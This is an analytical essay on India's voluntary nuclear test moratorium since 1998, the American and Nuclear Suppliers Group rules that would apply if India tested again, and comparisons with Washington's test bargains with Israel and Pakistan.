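India has not exploded a nuclear device since 13 May 1998. Singh promised in 2005 to continue the halt in testing, and few of his other commitments caused as much argument in Congress. Outsiders can check whether India is keeping this promise without entering an Indian site, and American law sets out in some detail what should happen if India breaks it.

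### A promise older than the deal

Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee announced the moratorium soon after India's five tests of 11 and 13 May 1998. On 27 May he told parliament that India would "observe a voluntary moratorium" on underground test explosions and was willing to make it legally binding (Parliament of India, *Statement by Prime Minister*, 1998). In June the UN Security Council urged India not to test again, which Vajpayee (1998) called "redundant" because India had already stopped. The offer to make the moratorium binding was still part of India's talks with Strobe Talbott that December, according to the Rajya Sabha (1998), the upper house of parliament.

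India never made the promise binding. The obvious way was to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and bans all nuclear explosions. The treaty can't take effect until 44 named countries, including India, have ratified it. India had called for a "standstill agreement" on testing as early as 1954 and took part in the treaty negotiations, but it refused to sign. According to a paper that Vajpayee gave parliament in 1998, signing in 1996 would have held India's nuclear potential at "an unacceptably low level", and the treaty did not advance disarmament. The United States was in a weak position to press India to sign after the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

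When Singh promised Bush that the moratorium would continue, India had already observed it for seven years. Foreign Minister Pranab Mukherjee repeated the promise on 5 September 2008, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group was deciding whether to open trade with India. In *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (2008), he declared that India remained committed to a "voluntary, unilateral moratorium". Because the commitment was voluntary and unilateral, India could withdraw it on its own without breaking any treaty.

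The moratorium doesn't limit the number of weapons, and India has built most of its warheads since it stopped testing. About 30 of them are for new missiles still in production, according to an estimate reported in Hindustan Times' *India's nuclear arsenal estimated at 190 warheads* (2026).

### How other countries would know

An underground explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, while an earthquake makes two blocks of rock slide past each other. They produce different mixes of seismic waves, so seismologists can usually tell them apart, and they can locate the source by comparing arrival times at several stations. Radioactive gases such as xenon may also seep out of the ground and drift to air samplers. Although the test ban treaty is not in force, the organization preparing for it runs a worldwide network that monitors seismic waves, radioactive gases, and sound waves in the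 air and oceans. In 2006 the network detected North Korea's first test, which had a yield of less than one kiloton.

On 11 May 1998, India exploded three devices simultaneously: a fission bomb, a low-yield device and a thermonuclear device, or hydrogen bomb. The government announced that day that the yields were "in line with expected values", according to the Press Information Bureau. Indian scientists later put the thermonuclear device's yield at about 45 kilotons and the combined yield of all three at nearly 60.

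Foreign stations measured a magnitude of about 5.2. Seismologists convert magnitude into yield with formulas fitted to explosions of known size. One of these, based on Soviet tests in hard rock in Kazakhstan, is:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

With this formula, a magnitude of 5.2 corresponds to 10 kilotons, and a 60-kiloton explosion should have measured about 5.8. The result is rough because rock varies from place to place, but most foreign estimates of the day's total yield fell between about 10 and 25 kilotons.

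India exploded two more devices on 13 May and put their combined yield at about 0.8 kilotons. By the same formula, that yield should have produced a magnitude of 4.4, which is easy to detect. A sensitive station at Nilore, in Pakistan, had clearly recorded the explosions of 11 May, but neither it nor any other foreign station reported those of 13 May. Either the devices were weaker than India claimed or the loose desert sand absorbed much of their energy. India could therefore perhaps carry out a very small test without anyone else being sure it had done so, but it could not hide a full test of a hydrogen bomb, which is the kind of test it has most reason to want.

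### Did the hydrogen bomb work?

In August 2009 K. Santhanam, who had coordinated the defense research organization's part in the 1998 tests, said publicly that the thermonuclear device had yielded far less than its designers intended. He pointed out that the fission bomb had left a large crater, while the thermonuclear device, supposedly much more powerful, had barely damaged its shaft. He concluded that India should not sign the test ban treaty and would need to test again. P. K. Iyengar, a former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, had expressed similar doubts.

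The government rejected the claim. Anil Kakodkar, the atomic energy chief, and R. Chidambaram, who had led the design work, said several independent measurements had confirmed the yield, including chemical analysis of radioactive rock from the test site. They said the magnitude was low because the explosions took place at the same moment about a kilometer apart, so the waves partly canceled one another in some directions.

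The seismic evidence favors Santhanam but can't settle the dispute, because a seismometer records only the combined effect of simultaneous explosions. If the fission bomb produced the 12 to 15 kilotons India claims, a total yield of 10 to 25 kilotons leaves at most 13 for the thermonuclear device, which would mean its second, more powerful stage largely failed. The rock analysis could provide better evidence, but India has not released enough of the data for outsiders to check it.

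This dispute affects how far anyone can rely on the moratorium. If the device worked, India gave up little by stopping. If it failed, every Indian government since 1998 has accepted an arsenal without a proven hydrogen bomb, and the scientists who want one still have a reason to ask for another test. Fission bombs may be enough, since a weapon of 12 to 15 kilotons is about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

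Calls for India to test grew louder after October 2025, when President Trump ordered the Pentagon to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He then said that Pakistan was among the countries testing in secret. Some Indian commentators argued that India should be ready to follow if others resumed testing, but the government has kept the moratorium.

### What American law requires

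Three provisions of American law deal directly with an Indian test. Under section 106 of the Hyde Act, India's exemptions "cease to be effective" if the president determines that India has exploded a nuclear device after 18 December 2006, according to the U.S. Code. Section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act, found in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, stops nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state that has tested since March 1978. American law classifies India as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Section 123(a)(4) of the same act requires a cooperation agreement to give the United States the right to take back what it has supplied if the partner tests.

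| Provision | What the president must decide | What follows | Can the president soften it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyde Act, section 106 | That India has tested | India's special exemptions lapse | The section has no waiver |
| Atomic Energy Act, section 129 | That India has tested | Nuclear exports stop | Yes, after a review by Congress |
| Atomic Energy Act, section 123(a)(4) | Whether to use the right of return | India must give back American items | Yes, by not asking for them |

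Bush used the Hyde Act to excuse India from comprehensive safeguards and to disregard both its continuing weapons work and its actions before 18 July 2005, including the 1998 tests. If a new test caused these exemptions to lapse, the lack of comprehensive safeguards, the weapons work and the earlier actions would again be obstacles to trade, in addition to the new test itself.

Before a waiver under section 129 can take effect, the president must send Congress the reasons for it and wait 60 days of continuous session, not counting long recesses. If Congress passes a joint resolution against the waiver in that time, the president can veto the resolution, so opponents would probably need two-thirds of both houses to block the waiver.

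Until 2008, the text of section 129 let Congress block a waiver by concurrent resolution, which doesn't go to the president. Congress changed this in the law that approved the agreement with India. The change was smaller than it looks, because the Supreme Court had already ruled in 1983 that Congress can't overturn executive decisions this way.

Some senators wanted a firmer rule, but on 1 October 2008, the day it approved the deal, the Senate rejected an amendment that would have ended nuclear trade if India tested (Isola 2010, *If India Tests*). Existing laws still provided for a cutoff after a test, and the president kept the power to waive it.

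### What the 123 agreement requires

American nuclear cooperation agreements usually prohibit testing explicitly, but India's doesn't mention testing. According to Isola, India kept out any wording that would have made a test a ground for ending supplies. The terms on ending cooperation are in Article 14 of the agreement, which the U.S. Department of State's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007) reproduces in full.

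Either country may end the agreement for any reason by giving one year's written notice. The country giving notice must state its reasons, and the two must "promptly hold consultations". It can stop cooperating before the year is up if it decides that consultations can't produce an acceptable solution.

India won some language that would help it defend a test. Both countries agree to consider whether the action that led to termination came from "serious concern about a changed security environment" or responded to similar actions by other states. If China or Pakistan tested first, India could point to this clause. But the clause only requires the two governments to take such circumstances into account, and it doesn't prevent the United States from ending the agreement.

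An Indian nuclear test would not in itself violate the agreement, provided that India used nothing obtained under the agreement. Article 9 bars India from using American material or equipment for any military purpose, but another article protects each country's military work with its own material. The United States would therefore probably rely on its general right to terminate the agreement rather than accuse India of a breach.

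Once cooperation stops, either side may demand its nuclear items back, including any plutonium made with them. The United States would have to consult India first and make the demand before the agreement ended. It would also have to give "special consideration" to keeping Indian reactors running, and pay the fair market value of everything it removed, plus the costs that removal caused. According to the agreement, using this right would have "profound implications" for relations between the two countries.

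Even then, part of the agreement would survive. The rules on safeguards, peaceful use and security would continue for as long as American items remained in India. American consent for India to reprocess spent fuel would also continue, but India could reprocess it only at a special safeguarded plant under agreed arrangements. A 2010 agreement allowed either country to suspend reprocessing only if it seriously threatened national security and suspension was unavoidable. That agreement does not list a nuclear test as a ground for suspension, but Washington could argue that a test created such a threat.

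### How each government read the text

In October 2007 the House Foreign Affairs Committee sent the State Department questions about the agreement. The answers became public on 2 September 2008, two days before the Nuclear Suppliers Group met. Carnegie Endowment's *Minding the Gaps* (2008) compares the answers with what Indian leaders had been telling their parliament.

The State Department wrote that after a test the United States could end all cooperation "immediately", including fuel supplies, and ask for its exports back. The American government could decide on its own to give notice and stop cooperation at the same time. Kakodkar had told Indian reporters that cooperation "cannot be stopped abruptly". Singh had assured parliament that the agreement did not affect India's right to test, and Mukherjee had assured members that it would not "tie the hands of a future government".

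These statements conflict less than they seem to, since India kept its right to test and the United States kept its right to stop trading if India did. The two countries disagree mainly over timing, and the American reading is stronger. Article 14 sets no minimum length for consultations and lets the country seeking to leave decide when they have failed. Article 2 has each country carry out the agreement under its own laws and licensing rules, so American officials could stop issuing licenses.

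Some Indian critics read the termination clause the same way as the State Department did. Chellaney (2007), in *Text of U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Accord Released*, argued that Article 14 gave the United States an "unfettered" right to end cooperation and so left India at its supplier's mercy.

The fuel assurances are harder to reconcile. India had reason to want them because, after Congress tightened export rules in 1978, the United States stopped supplying the Tarapur power station, which it had built and promised to fuel. Article 5.6 of the new agreement repeats the assurances in the Separation Plan, including American support for a lifetime fuel reserve and help in finding other suppliers, such as France, if deliveries fail.

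The Hyde Act, however, makes it American policy to seek to prevent other countries from supplying India if the United States has stopped doing so. It also calls for limiting India's fuel reserve to "reasonable reactor operating requirements". That limit came from an amendment by Barack Obama, then a senator, who wanted a cutoff to hurt India. If India tested, the agreement would seem to have American diplomats ask France to supply fuel, even though the Hyde Act would have them ask France to withhold it.

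The State Department said that Article 5.6 covers only disruptions that occur "through no fault of India's own" and that its assurances were not meant to "insulate India against the consequences of a nuclear explosive test". The two governments had not discussed what "reasonable" meant for the reserve. Mukherjee, however, had told parliament that the fuel provisions would keep India's reactors running if cooperation ceased.

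The agreement's wording favors India. Article 5.6 refers to "a disruption of fuel supplies" without mentioning fault, and Article 14 adds that ending cooperation is not meant to take away India's rights under 5.6. But India has no way to enforce its reading. The agreement provides only for negotiation, and American officials would follow American law. The Hyde Act, as Congress amended it in 2008, describes the assurances as "political commitments".

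India tried once more to settle the matter when Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice came to New Delhi in early October 2008. The Indian government wouldn't sign the agreement until Bush had signed the American law, reportedly hoping for a statement about what would happen to fuel supplies after a nuclear test. Bush said only that the law did not change the assurances his government had given, so each government could keep giving its own legislature the same account as before.

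### What the suppliers' waiver adds

Varadarajan (2007) reported that Indian officials had hoped the Nuclear Suppliers Group would not adopt a rule ending trade after a test. On 5 September 2008, diplomats told reporters that Mukherjee's pledge did not go far enough for some of the group's 45 members, according to Dawn's *No agreement at NSG over US-India N-deal*. The group approved the waiver the next day without an automatic cutoff.

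The *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) lists India's moratorium on nuclear testing among the steps India has "voluntarily taken" and bases the new trading policy on those steps "as reiterated by India on September 5". A test would not automatically end the waiver, though a member could reasonably argue that it removed part of the waiver's basis. If any member thinks circumstances require consultation, the group must meet and follow the procedure in its guidelines.

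Under that procedure, events such as "an explosion of a nuclear device" should lead to prompt consultations. Under the guidelines then in force (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2008), members should consider suspending nuclear transfers during the talks and avoid undercutting any measures other members take. They then "should agree" on a response, which could include ending transfers altogether. The group works by consensus, so Russia or France could block a joint cutoff, leaving each government to decide for itself.

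Japan gave a clearer warning in a note accompanying its 2016 nuclear agreement with India. The note recorded Japan's view that it could stop cooperating if India departed from Mukherjee's statement of September 2008. India said the note only recorded each side's views. Japan's position matters beyond its own sales because Japanese companies make large components for other countries' reactors.

### If India tested tomorrow

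Suppose that India exploded a hydrogen bomb underground tomorrow morning and announced it by the afternoon, as Vajpayee did in 1998.

1. **The president would have to decide that India had tested.** Sections 106 and 129 both depend on this finding, and neither sets a deadline for it. An announced test would leave little room for delay. A very small one that India denied would leave a good deal more, as the flash of 1979 did with Israel.

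2. **American nuclear exports would stop.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues no export licenses for nuclear equipment or fuel once the president has made the finding, under the rule in the eCFR's *Conduct resulting in termination of nuclear exports*. India's Hyde Act exemptions would lapse at the same time.

3. **A president who wanted to resume trade would probably need more than one waiver.** The waiver under section 129 would have to wait out its 60 days in Congress. Section 128, which bars exports to states without comprehensive safeguards, has a separate waiver procedure, under which Congress reviews a license each year. An approach that satisfied both would take months.

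4. **Washington could leave the 123 agreement, but it wouldn't have to.** The president could give a year's notice and stop cooperation as soon as consultations failed. The president could also leave the agreement in place while exports were suspended, which would make it easier to repair the relationship later.

5. **The United States could ask for its goods back.** This would mean little today, because it has supplied so little under the deal. If American companies had built power reactors in India, they could hardly dig out a radioactive reactor and ship it home. Fresh fuel would be the easiest thing to reclaim.

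6. **Other suppliers would make their own decisions.** Russia could continue to fuel the reactors it has built, and France, Kazakhstan and Canada could continue to sell uranium, unless the suppliers' group agreed to stop or their own agreements and laws prevented them. American diplomats would be under instructions to persuade them to stop.

The Glenn Amendment would also require the United States to cut off military and some other aid, as it did in 1998, and since 1994 American law has restricted bank loans to governments that test. Isola writes that Washington lost the will to maintain the 1998 sanctions as trade and regional security became more important, and Bush lifted the last of them in 2001. *Atal Bihari Vajpayee's Views on India's Nuclear Quest* (Oak, 2026) credits Vajpayee with turning the sanctions into an opportunity to improve relations, which eventually led to the nuclear deal.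 An Indian leader considering a test today would know that India's last tests led, within a decade, to better terms than it had before them.

India's reason for testing would probably matter as much as the law. Isola thought the United States would probably excuse an Indian test that followed open aggression by China or Pakistan, and might tolerate one that responded to a test by either country. A test to repair a weak design would be harder to excuse, as would one that set off Pakistani tests, as India's did in 1998.

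### What India has gained, and could lose

India's biggest gain has been access to foreign uranium. Soon after the waiver, in December 2008, the French company AREVA agreed to supply 300 tonnes, which it had delivered by March 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. By 2010 India also had nuclear agreements with Russia, Kazakhstan and Canada. Reactors that had run well below capacity for lack of fuel could run normally.

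That dependence gives suppliers some leverage. If all imports stopped, India's surplus of mined uranium, perhaps 150 to 200 tonnes a year, would cover at most a fifth of what its safeguarded heavy-water reactors need from abroad. The government would have to run down its reserves, run power stations at lower output, or take uranium from reactors outside safeguards.

The reserve determines how long India could hold out against a fuel cutoff. George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Isola quotes, expected that after several years of imports India could withstand an interruption, especially if it also mined more uranium. A cutoff by the United States alone would barely affect fuel supplies. When the Americans stopped fueling Tarapur, France took over, and China and Russia later supplied the station too. A cutoff by all the main suppliers would be serious, but Russia and France would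 have to join it.

Foreign reactors have been slower to arrive than foreign fuel. Russia was building two at Kudankulam before the waiver and has since begun four more. AREVA signed a memorandum in February 2009 about building up to six, but construction has not begun. Nuclear power supplies only about 3 percent of India's electricity, so even a long interruption would hurt some regions badly but would not cripple the whole country.

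### Why American reactors were held up

The United States won the waiver for India, but American companies have hardly benefited, and no American reactor has started up in India under the deal. A trade group had estimated that the business might be worth $130 billion by 2030. In September 2008 India's foreign secretary, Shivshankar Menon, wrote that India intended to seek American reactors with at least 10,000 megawatts of capacity at two sites. He added that any contract would have to make commercial sense, so India hasn't broken a promise by not signing one.

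A large part of the reason is a law that India passed in August 2010. In most countries, only the operator of a nuclear plant pays for an accident, not its suppliers. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, an international agreement that India signed that October, follows the same principle. But the Indian law let the operator recover money from a supplier whose faulty equipment had caused the accident. Many Indians remembered the 1984 gas leak at an American-owned chemical plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, and did not want to shield foreign companies from liability for another disaster.

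Many observers thought India's law was inconsistent with the convention, though India's atomic energy chief insisted it was compatible. American officials said the law should be consistent with the convention and that India needed to take further steps. India issued regulations in November 2011, but American officials said the issue was still unresolved. The American company Westinghouse signed a memorandum with India's state nuclear operator in June 2012, and the State Department repeated its concerns about liability the following day.

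Liability was one of several obstacles. The two governments also had to agree on how India would account for American technology. By 2012, India had given the required assurances for several state-owned bodies but not for private companies. Westinghouse's reactors also cost more than those India could build itself, and the company went bankrupt in 2017. French and Russian companies shared the American worries about liability, but the Russian government was willing to go ahead.

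### What the SHANTI Act changes

The SHANTI Act of December 2025 replaced the 2010 liability law and the older law that had reserved nuclear power for the government. Private Indian companies may now build and run reactors, but the government keeps control of sensitive work such as enrichment and reprocessing.

The act also drops the supplier liability that foreign companies had objected to. An operator can now recover money from a supplier if their contract provides for it, or if someone caused the accident deliberately. Faulty equipment alone is no longer grounds for recovery. The operator's liability now depends on the size of the plant. The government issued draft rules under the act in 2026, and foreign companies will want the final version before they commit billions of dollars.

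If the act succeeds, India will have more to lose from a nuclear test. American-supplied reactors need fuel, spare parts and technical support for decades, and some of these would be hard to replace. Private Indian investors would also have money at stake, which would give them reason to argue against a test. But American companies would lose contracts if cooperation ended, and Isola expected commercial interests to make an American president less likely to end it. That pressure would grow with every reactor sold.

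It is hard to show that the penalty has restrained India so far. Vajpayee stopped testing seven years before anyone offered India a nuclear deal, and the government maintains that it doesn't need more tests. The trade has probably strengthened a decision that India had already made. The penalty's effect would be easier to judge if China or Pakistan tested a bomb and Indian scientists asked to do the same.

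### The annual reports to Congress

Congress wanted to know whether India was keeping its promises, even if India never conducted another nuclear test. The Hyde Act requires the president to keep the relevant committees "fully and currently informed" of any significant failure by India to honor the 2005 joint statement, the Separation Plan or its agreements. The act, as codified in the U.S. Code, also requires a detailed annual report in which the president must either assess that India is in full compliance or identify each problem and explain what the United States has done about it.

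The report must also estimate how much uranium India mined in the previous year, how much of it probably went into weapons, and how fast India was making bombs. It must analyze whether American cooperation was helping the weapons program in any way, including by supplying fuel that let India produce more plutonium elsewhere. Outside researchers have had to estimate most of these things themselves.

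The first report was due in early June 2009, 180 days after the 123 agreement took effect. Obama delegated the task to the secretary of state on 27 April 2010, almost 11 months after that deadline. The first report may still have been on time, since officials could have prepared one for the president's signature. The public record doesn't make clear whether successive administrations have filed the report every year, or what they concluded about India's compliance.

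The law adds to this uncertainty. Each report must be unclassified, apart from an optional secret annex, but the president has to send it only to the committees, and nobody has to publish it. After the first year, officials may submit it with a broader annual report on proliferation. The act sets no penalty for a report that is late, incomplete or missing.

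## Why some conditions were kept and others were not

Washington imposed or considered 14 conditions on the two programs. India has clearly kept two of them, and nobody has shown that it broke a third condition. For each condition, the table lists the answers to the same four questions and the outcome.

| Condition | Wording | Would a breach show? | Who could check | Cost of a breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
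| Israel: admit visitors to Dimona twice a year | Clear, but Israel never accepted the schedule | A missed visit would; secret reprocessing would not | American scientists, as guests | Kennedy threatened to reconsider American support | Dropped |
| Israel: sign the NPT | Clear | Yes | Anyone | None | Dropped |
| Israel: not possess nuclear weapons | Clear, until Israel substituted "not become a nuclear power" | Rarely | American intelligence | None | Dropped |
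| Israel: no Jericho missiles for three years | Clear | Partly | American intelligence | None | Dropped for a weaker promise |
| Israel: stay silent about the bomb | Unwritten | Yes | Washington | None known | Kept in letter |
| Israel: not test | Unwritten | Usually | American satellites and officials | From 1977, military aid | Unverifiable |
| India: open civilian sites | Firm for 14 reactors; otherwise India defines "civilian" | Yes, on the IAEA's list | IAEA | Less access to foreign fuel | Kept for the reactors |
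| India: sign an Additional Protocol | No set contents or deadline | Yes | IAEA | None | Kept in letter |
| India: continue the halt to testing | Clear | Yes, unless the test was tiny | Foreign monitoring stations | American nuclear trade, perhaps other suppliers' too | Kept |
| India: stop making bomb material | – | – | – | – | Never imposed |
| India: work towards a treaty ending production | Vague | Only if India openly opposed it | American officials | None specified | Kept in letter |
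| India: not spread enrichment or reprocessing technology | Clear | Not always | Foreign intelligence | American nuclear exports | No known breach |
| India: control other sensitive exports | Clear on laws | Only if someone notices a shipment | Foreign governments | American nuclear exports | Kept in law; enforcement unverifiable |
| India: seek American reactors | An intention, if the price was right | Yes | Anyone | None | Kept in letter |

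### Four explanations

States may keep promises because they already wanted to do what they promised. India had stopped testing seven years before Singh promised that the halt would continue, and it had just passed an export-control law. Israel had been hiding its nuclear program since the 1950s, so Nixon was asking it to continue. But India also gave up things it had reason to keep. It shut down CIRUS, one of its two main sources of weapons plutonium, and opened eight previously closed reactors to inspectors. It did this to get foreign fuel and technology, so both the offer and India's own preferences mattered.

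Some breaches would also have been easy to detect. Seismometers around the world would pick up a full-scale Indian test, and anyone can compare the IAEA's list of reactors with the Separation Plan. Israel, by contrast, made its plutonium in a hidden underground plant at Dimona. But visibility didn't always lead to conditions being kept or enforced. It was public knowledge that Israel hadn't signed the NPT, and Olmert listed Israel among the nuclear powers on German television. An American satellite recorded the 1979 flash, but Carter's government never publicly said who had caused it.

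Fear of penalties explains less than the number of sanctions laws would suggest. Israel has kept quiet about its program for 57 years with no known penalty for speaking. But fear does seem to have delayed India once. Weiss recounts that in 1995 supporters of the bomb pressed Prime Minister Narasimha Rao to authorize tests. Rao's reviews concluded that testing could hurt the economy, partly because of a stringent American sanctions law passed the year before, and India postponed the tests. Vajpayee's government went ahead in 1998. By Weiss's account, it expected Pakistan to test too, which would oblige Washington to punish both countries. It also expected that Washington would not want to risk the collapse of Pakistan's weaker economy for long.

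The fourth explanation is that the two sides softened some conditions until the state accepting them could meet them. India decides which of its sites count as civilian, and its Additional Protocol adds only one new reporting duty. Israel would not promise to do without nuclear weapons, so Washington settled for Israel not testing or declaring them. Softening explains more of the cases in the table than any other explanation, including most of the conditions that were kept only in letter. It doesn't explain the halt to testing or India's compliance on the 14 reactors, where the condition set a number and a deadline. It also doesn't explain why the United States, much the stronger party, kept accepting weaker terms.

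### Bargains over nuclear tests

The historian Or Rabinowitz's book *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* argues that the 1969 understanding with Israel was the first of three Cold War deals over nuclear tests, rather than a special exception for a close friend. The other two were with South Africa and Pakistan. Rajiv's review, which has the same title, describes the deals as informal understandings in which Washington turned a "blind eye" to a country's weapons program as long as the country did not test a weapon.

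According to Gavin, Kampani and colleagues (2015) in *Roundtable on Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*, Rabinowitz also stresses how little leverage Washington had over India, which was neither an ally nor an adversary. The United States had less to withhold from India than from states that relied on it for weapons.

*Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller, 2015) argues that the United States did try to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from getting the bomb and, when that failed, tried to prevent further steps such as testing. On this view, Washington softened its conditions because it was retreating to limits it thought it could maintain. That fits the summer of 1969 fairly well, when American officials asked Israel for much more than Nixon eventually accepted.

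A test ban may also have been easy to maintain because a country that accepted it could still have a bomb it trusted. In November 1984, Senator John Glenn told the head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission that Pakistan was doing what Israel had done, developing weapons but "stopping short of testing". Burr (2015), in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, found notes on a State Department paper suggesting that American experts thought Pakistan could have "high confidence" in its weapons without a test.

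### Reagan's limits for Pakistan

Pakistan is the most useful of Rabinowitz's comparisons because declassified papers show how much Washington knew when deciding whether to enforce its terms. In 1979, Carter suspended aid to Pakistan under the Symington Amendment after the United States discovered an enrichment plant at Kahuta. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main channel for American help to the Afghan resistance. Within weeks, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that Washington would set the nuclear issue "aside for the time being", according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*.

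President Ronald Reagan's administration got Congress to waive the Symington Amendment for five years and offered Pakistan a multibillion-dollar aid package along with F-16 fighters. Congress insisted that aid would stop if Pakistan tested a nuclear weapon.

In 1982 American officials found that Pakistani agents were trying to buy metal hemispheres for nuclear devices. Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq. Zia denied having a weapons program and said Pakistan would not "embarrass" the American government. Walters reported that Zia either didn't know the facts or was the "most superb and patriotic liar" he had ever met. Walters returned in October with drawings of bomb designs, and Zia gave his "word of honor" that Pakistan would not develop a nuclear device. The next month Secretary of State George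 Shultz told Reagan there was "overwhelming evidence that Zia has been breaking his assurances".

Reagan set out his limits when Zia visited Washington that December. A paper given to Pakistan's foreign minister in May 1984 repeated them. It appears in the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program and US Security Assistance* (1986), a secret memo by the agency's director, Kenneth Adelman. The United States would be "obligated to terminate security assistance" if Pakistan did any of these things:

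- assembled or tested a nuclear device
- transferred technology for such a device
- violated international safeguards
- reprocessed spent fuel outside safeguards

These limits left out enrichment, Pakistan's main route to a bomb. In September 1984 Reagan added a ceiling of 5 percent uranium-235, about the level of power-reactor fuel. His officials disagreed about the penalty for exceeding it. Burr reports that Adelman wanted to threaten explicitly to end aid, while the Pentagon preferred to warn of the "gravest impact". Reagan wrote to Zia that going above 5 percent would have "the same implications for our security program and relationship" as breaking the earlier limits. Zia could infer that aid was at risk, but the letter did not mention cutting it off.

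Zia had accepted the 5 percent ceiling in conversation with the American ambassador. His written reply to Reagan in November did not mention it, though he promised again not to embarrass the administration. Some officials considered delaying a shipment of Sidewinder missiles in response, but in March 1985 the administration notified Congress that it would supply 500 of them.

### The yearly certificate

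Glenn wanted to make aid depend on the president certifying that Pakistan neither had nor was developing a nuclear weapon. In 1985 the White House and its allies won a weaker version, known as the Pressler Amendment after Senator Larry Pressler. Each year the president had to certify that Pakistan did not "possess" a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. Pakistan could therefore keep working on a bomb without automatically losing its aid.

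Pakistan may have had little reason to fear even this. A Pakistani nuclear historian writes in Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* (2017) that Pakistan agreed to the amendment on a clear understanding that the certificates would continue as long as the aid package did.

By June 1986, Adelman thought the certificate was hard to defend. He reported in a memo that Pakistan had broken the 5 percent limit, that Zia had lied about it when confronted, and that Pakistan had made enough highly enriched uranium for one or more devices. The government had defined possession to include having all the elements needed to assemble a device quickly. Adelman proposed that Reagan halt all action on military sales while he reviewed the problem, and predicted that Zia would back down. But the State Department assessed that Pakistan did not possess a device, and Reagan signed the certificate that fall.

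In July 1987 American customs officials arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy special steel suited to enrichment centrifuges. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) describes what followed. In August Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, told Zia that Kahuta had apparently enriched uranium above 90 percent. Zia laughed this off and said the Americans would have to accept his word. On 17 December a jury convicted Pervez of conspiracy and other charges. The same day, Reagan told Congress that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device.

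The Solarz Amendment, also passed in 1985, required Washington to cut off aid to any government that tried to smuggle materials for a bomb out of the United States. Reagan invoked it in January 1988 and then waived it on security grounds.

### The cutoff of 1990 and the tests of 1998

Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, signed another certificate, the *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, on 5 October 1989. He could not sign another in October 1990, so the Pressler Amendment's ban on most aid took effect. The 28 more F-16s that Pakistan had ordered stayed in the United States. Pakistan had paid about $650 million for 17 of them, according to *Pakistan and the F-16's* (Pressler, 1995).

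Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989, which removed much of Washington's reason for overlooking Pakistan's bomb. The aid law referred to helping Pakistanis with the burdens "imposed by the presence of Soviet forces in Afghanistan" (OpenJurist, *22 USC 2375*). But Bush certified Pakistan eight months after the withdrawal, so the withdrawal can't fully explain the timing.

Pressler argued that the cutoff had led Pakistan to stop producing highly enriched uranium, which $5 billion in aid had not done. He was defending his own law, but his claim fits Adelman's prediction that Pakistan would stop if it had to choose between enrichment and aid. Adelman also saw that stopping would be fairly easy because Zia already had some bomb-grade material. A real penalty in 1984 or 1985 might have stopped Pakistan before it had enough material for a bomb, but by 1990 a penalty could do little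 more than limit how many bombs it built.

The delay also made it less clear what Washington was punishing, because Pakistan had broken the enrichment limit for years while the aid continued. According to Dawn, many Pakistanis concluded that the United States had used their country against the Soviets and then discarded it, though the historian points out that Pakistan had been warned. A government has less reason to show restraint if it thinks penalties depend on how useful it is to Washington.

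When India tested in May 1998, President Bill Clinton imposed sanctions within two days. Pakistan could see that testing would bring sanctions, but it tested anyway, on 28 and 30 May. It had already lost most American military aid eight years earlier, so Washington had less left to threaten it with. Clinton imposed similar sanctions on Pakistan on 30 May, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000).

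The sanctions soon affected American farmers. Pakistan was about to invite bids for $40 million worth of wheat, and without the usual export credit guarantees, American bids would probably have been uncompetitive. Congress exempted agricultural assistance on 14 July, two months after the first Indian test, according to Weiss. In October Congress let Clinton waive many of the other sanctions for a year, and it later removed the time limit, according to the Congressional Research Service (1999). Weiss calls the sanctions policy a "Potemkin village", though embargoes on nuclear and other advanced technology remained.

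### Why Washington was slow to find a breach

Finding Pakistan in breach would have hurt the United States too. In 1985 CIA analysts warned that if Washington cut off aid over the bomb, Zia would reduce his support for the Afghan resistance and speed up his nuclear work. U.S. officials therefore had some reason not to learn too much. The Wilson Center reports that they feared hearing the "truth" from Pakistan because they could then no longer certify the country to Congress. Carter had faced a similar problem over the 1979 flash.

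Public knowledge mattered more than what officials knew in private. By early 1987 Zia had said openly that Pakistan could build a bomb whenever it wished. Richard Murphy, the State Department official responsible for the region, warned Shultz that Zia was nearing a threshold he could not cross "without blatantly violating his pledge not to embarrass the President". American intelligence had already found that Zia had broken the limit on enrichment, but Murphy now worried that a more public breach would leave Reagan unable to defend the aid.

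Harsh penalties may have made officials more reluctant to find breaches. Representative James Leach said in 1987 that the Solarz Amendment put an administration "so much on the spot" that a waiver was "virtually inevitable". He suggested intermediate sanctions, such as cutting part of the aid. Adelman's proposed freeze on military sales would have been another way to respond without ending the relationship. Reagan didn't try the freeze, so nobody knows whether Zia would have given way.

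The Arms Control Association's *Israel, India, and Pakistan* argues that American officials also judged other countries' arsenals largely by whether their owners might attack the United States. None of these three posed such a threat, so American opposition to their programs was sometimes significant but rarely lasted. Weiss adds that some of George W. Bush's advisers saw a nuclear-armed India as a useful counterweight to China. Those advisers had no obvious interest in holding India to strict terms.

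### The case for overlooking breaches

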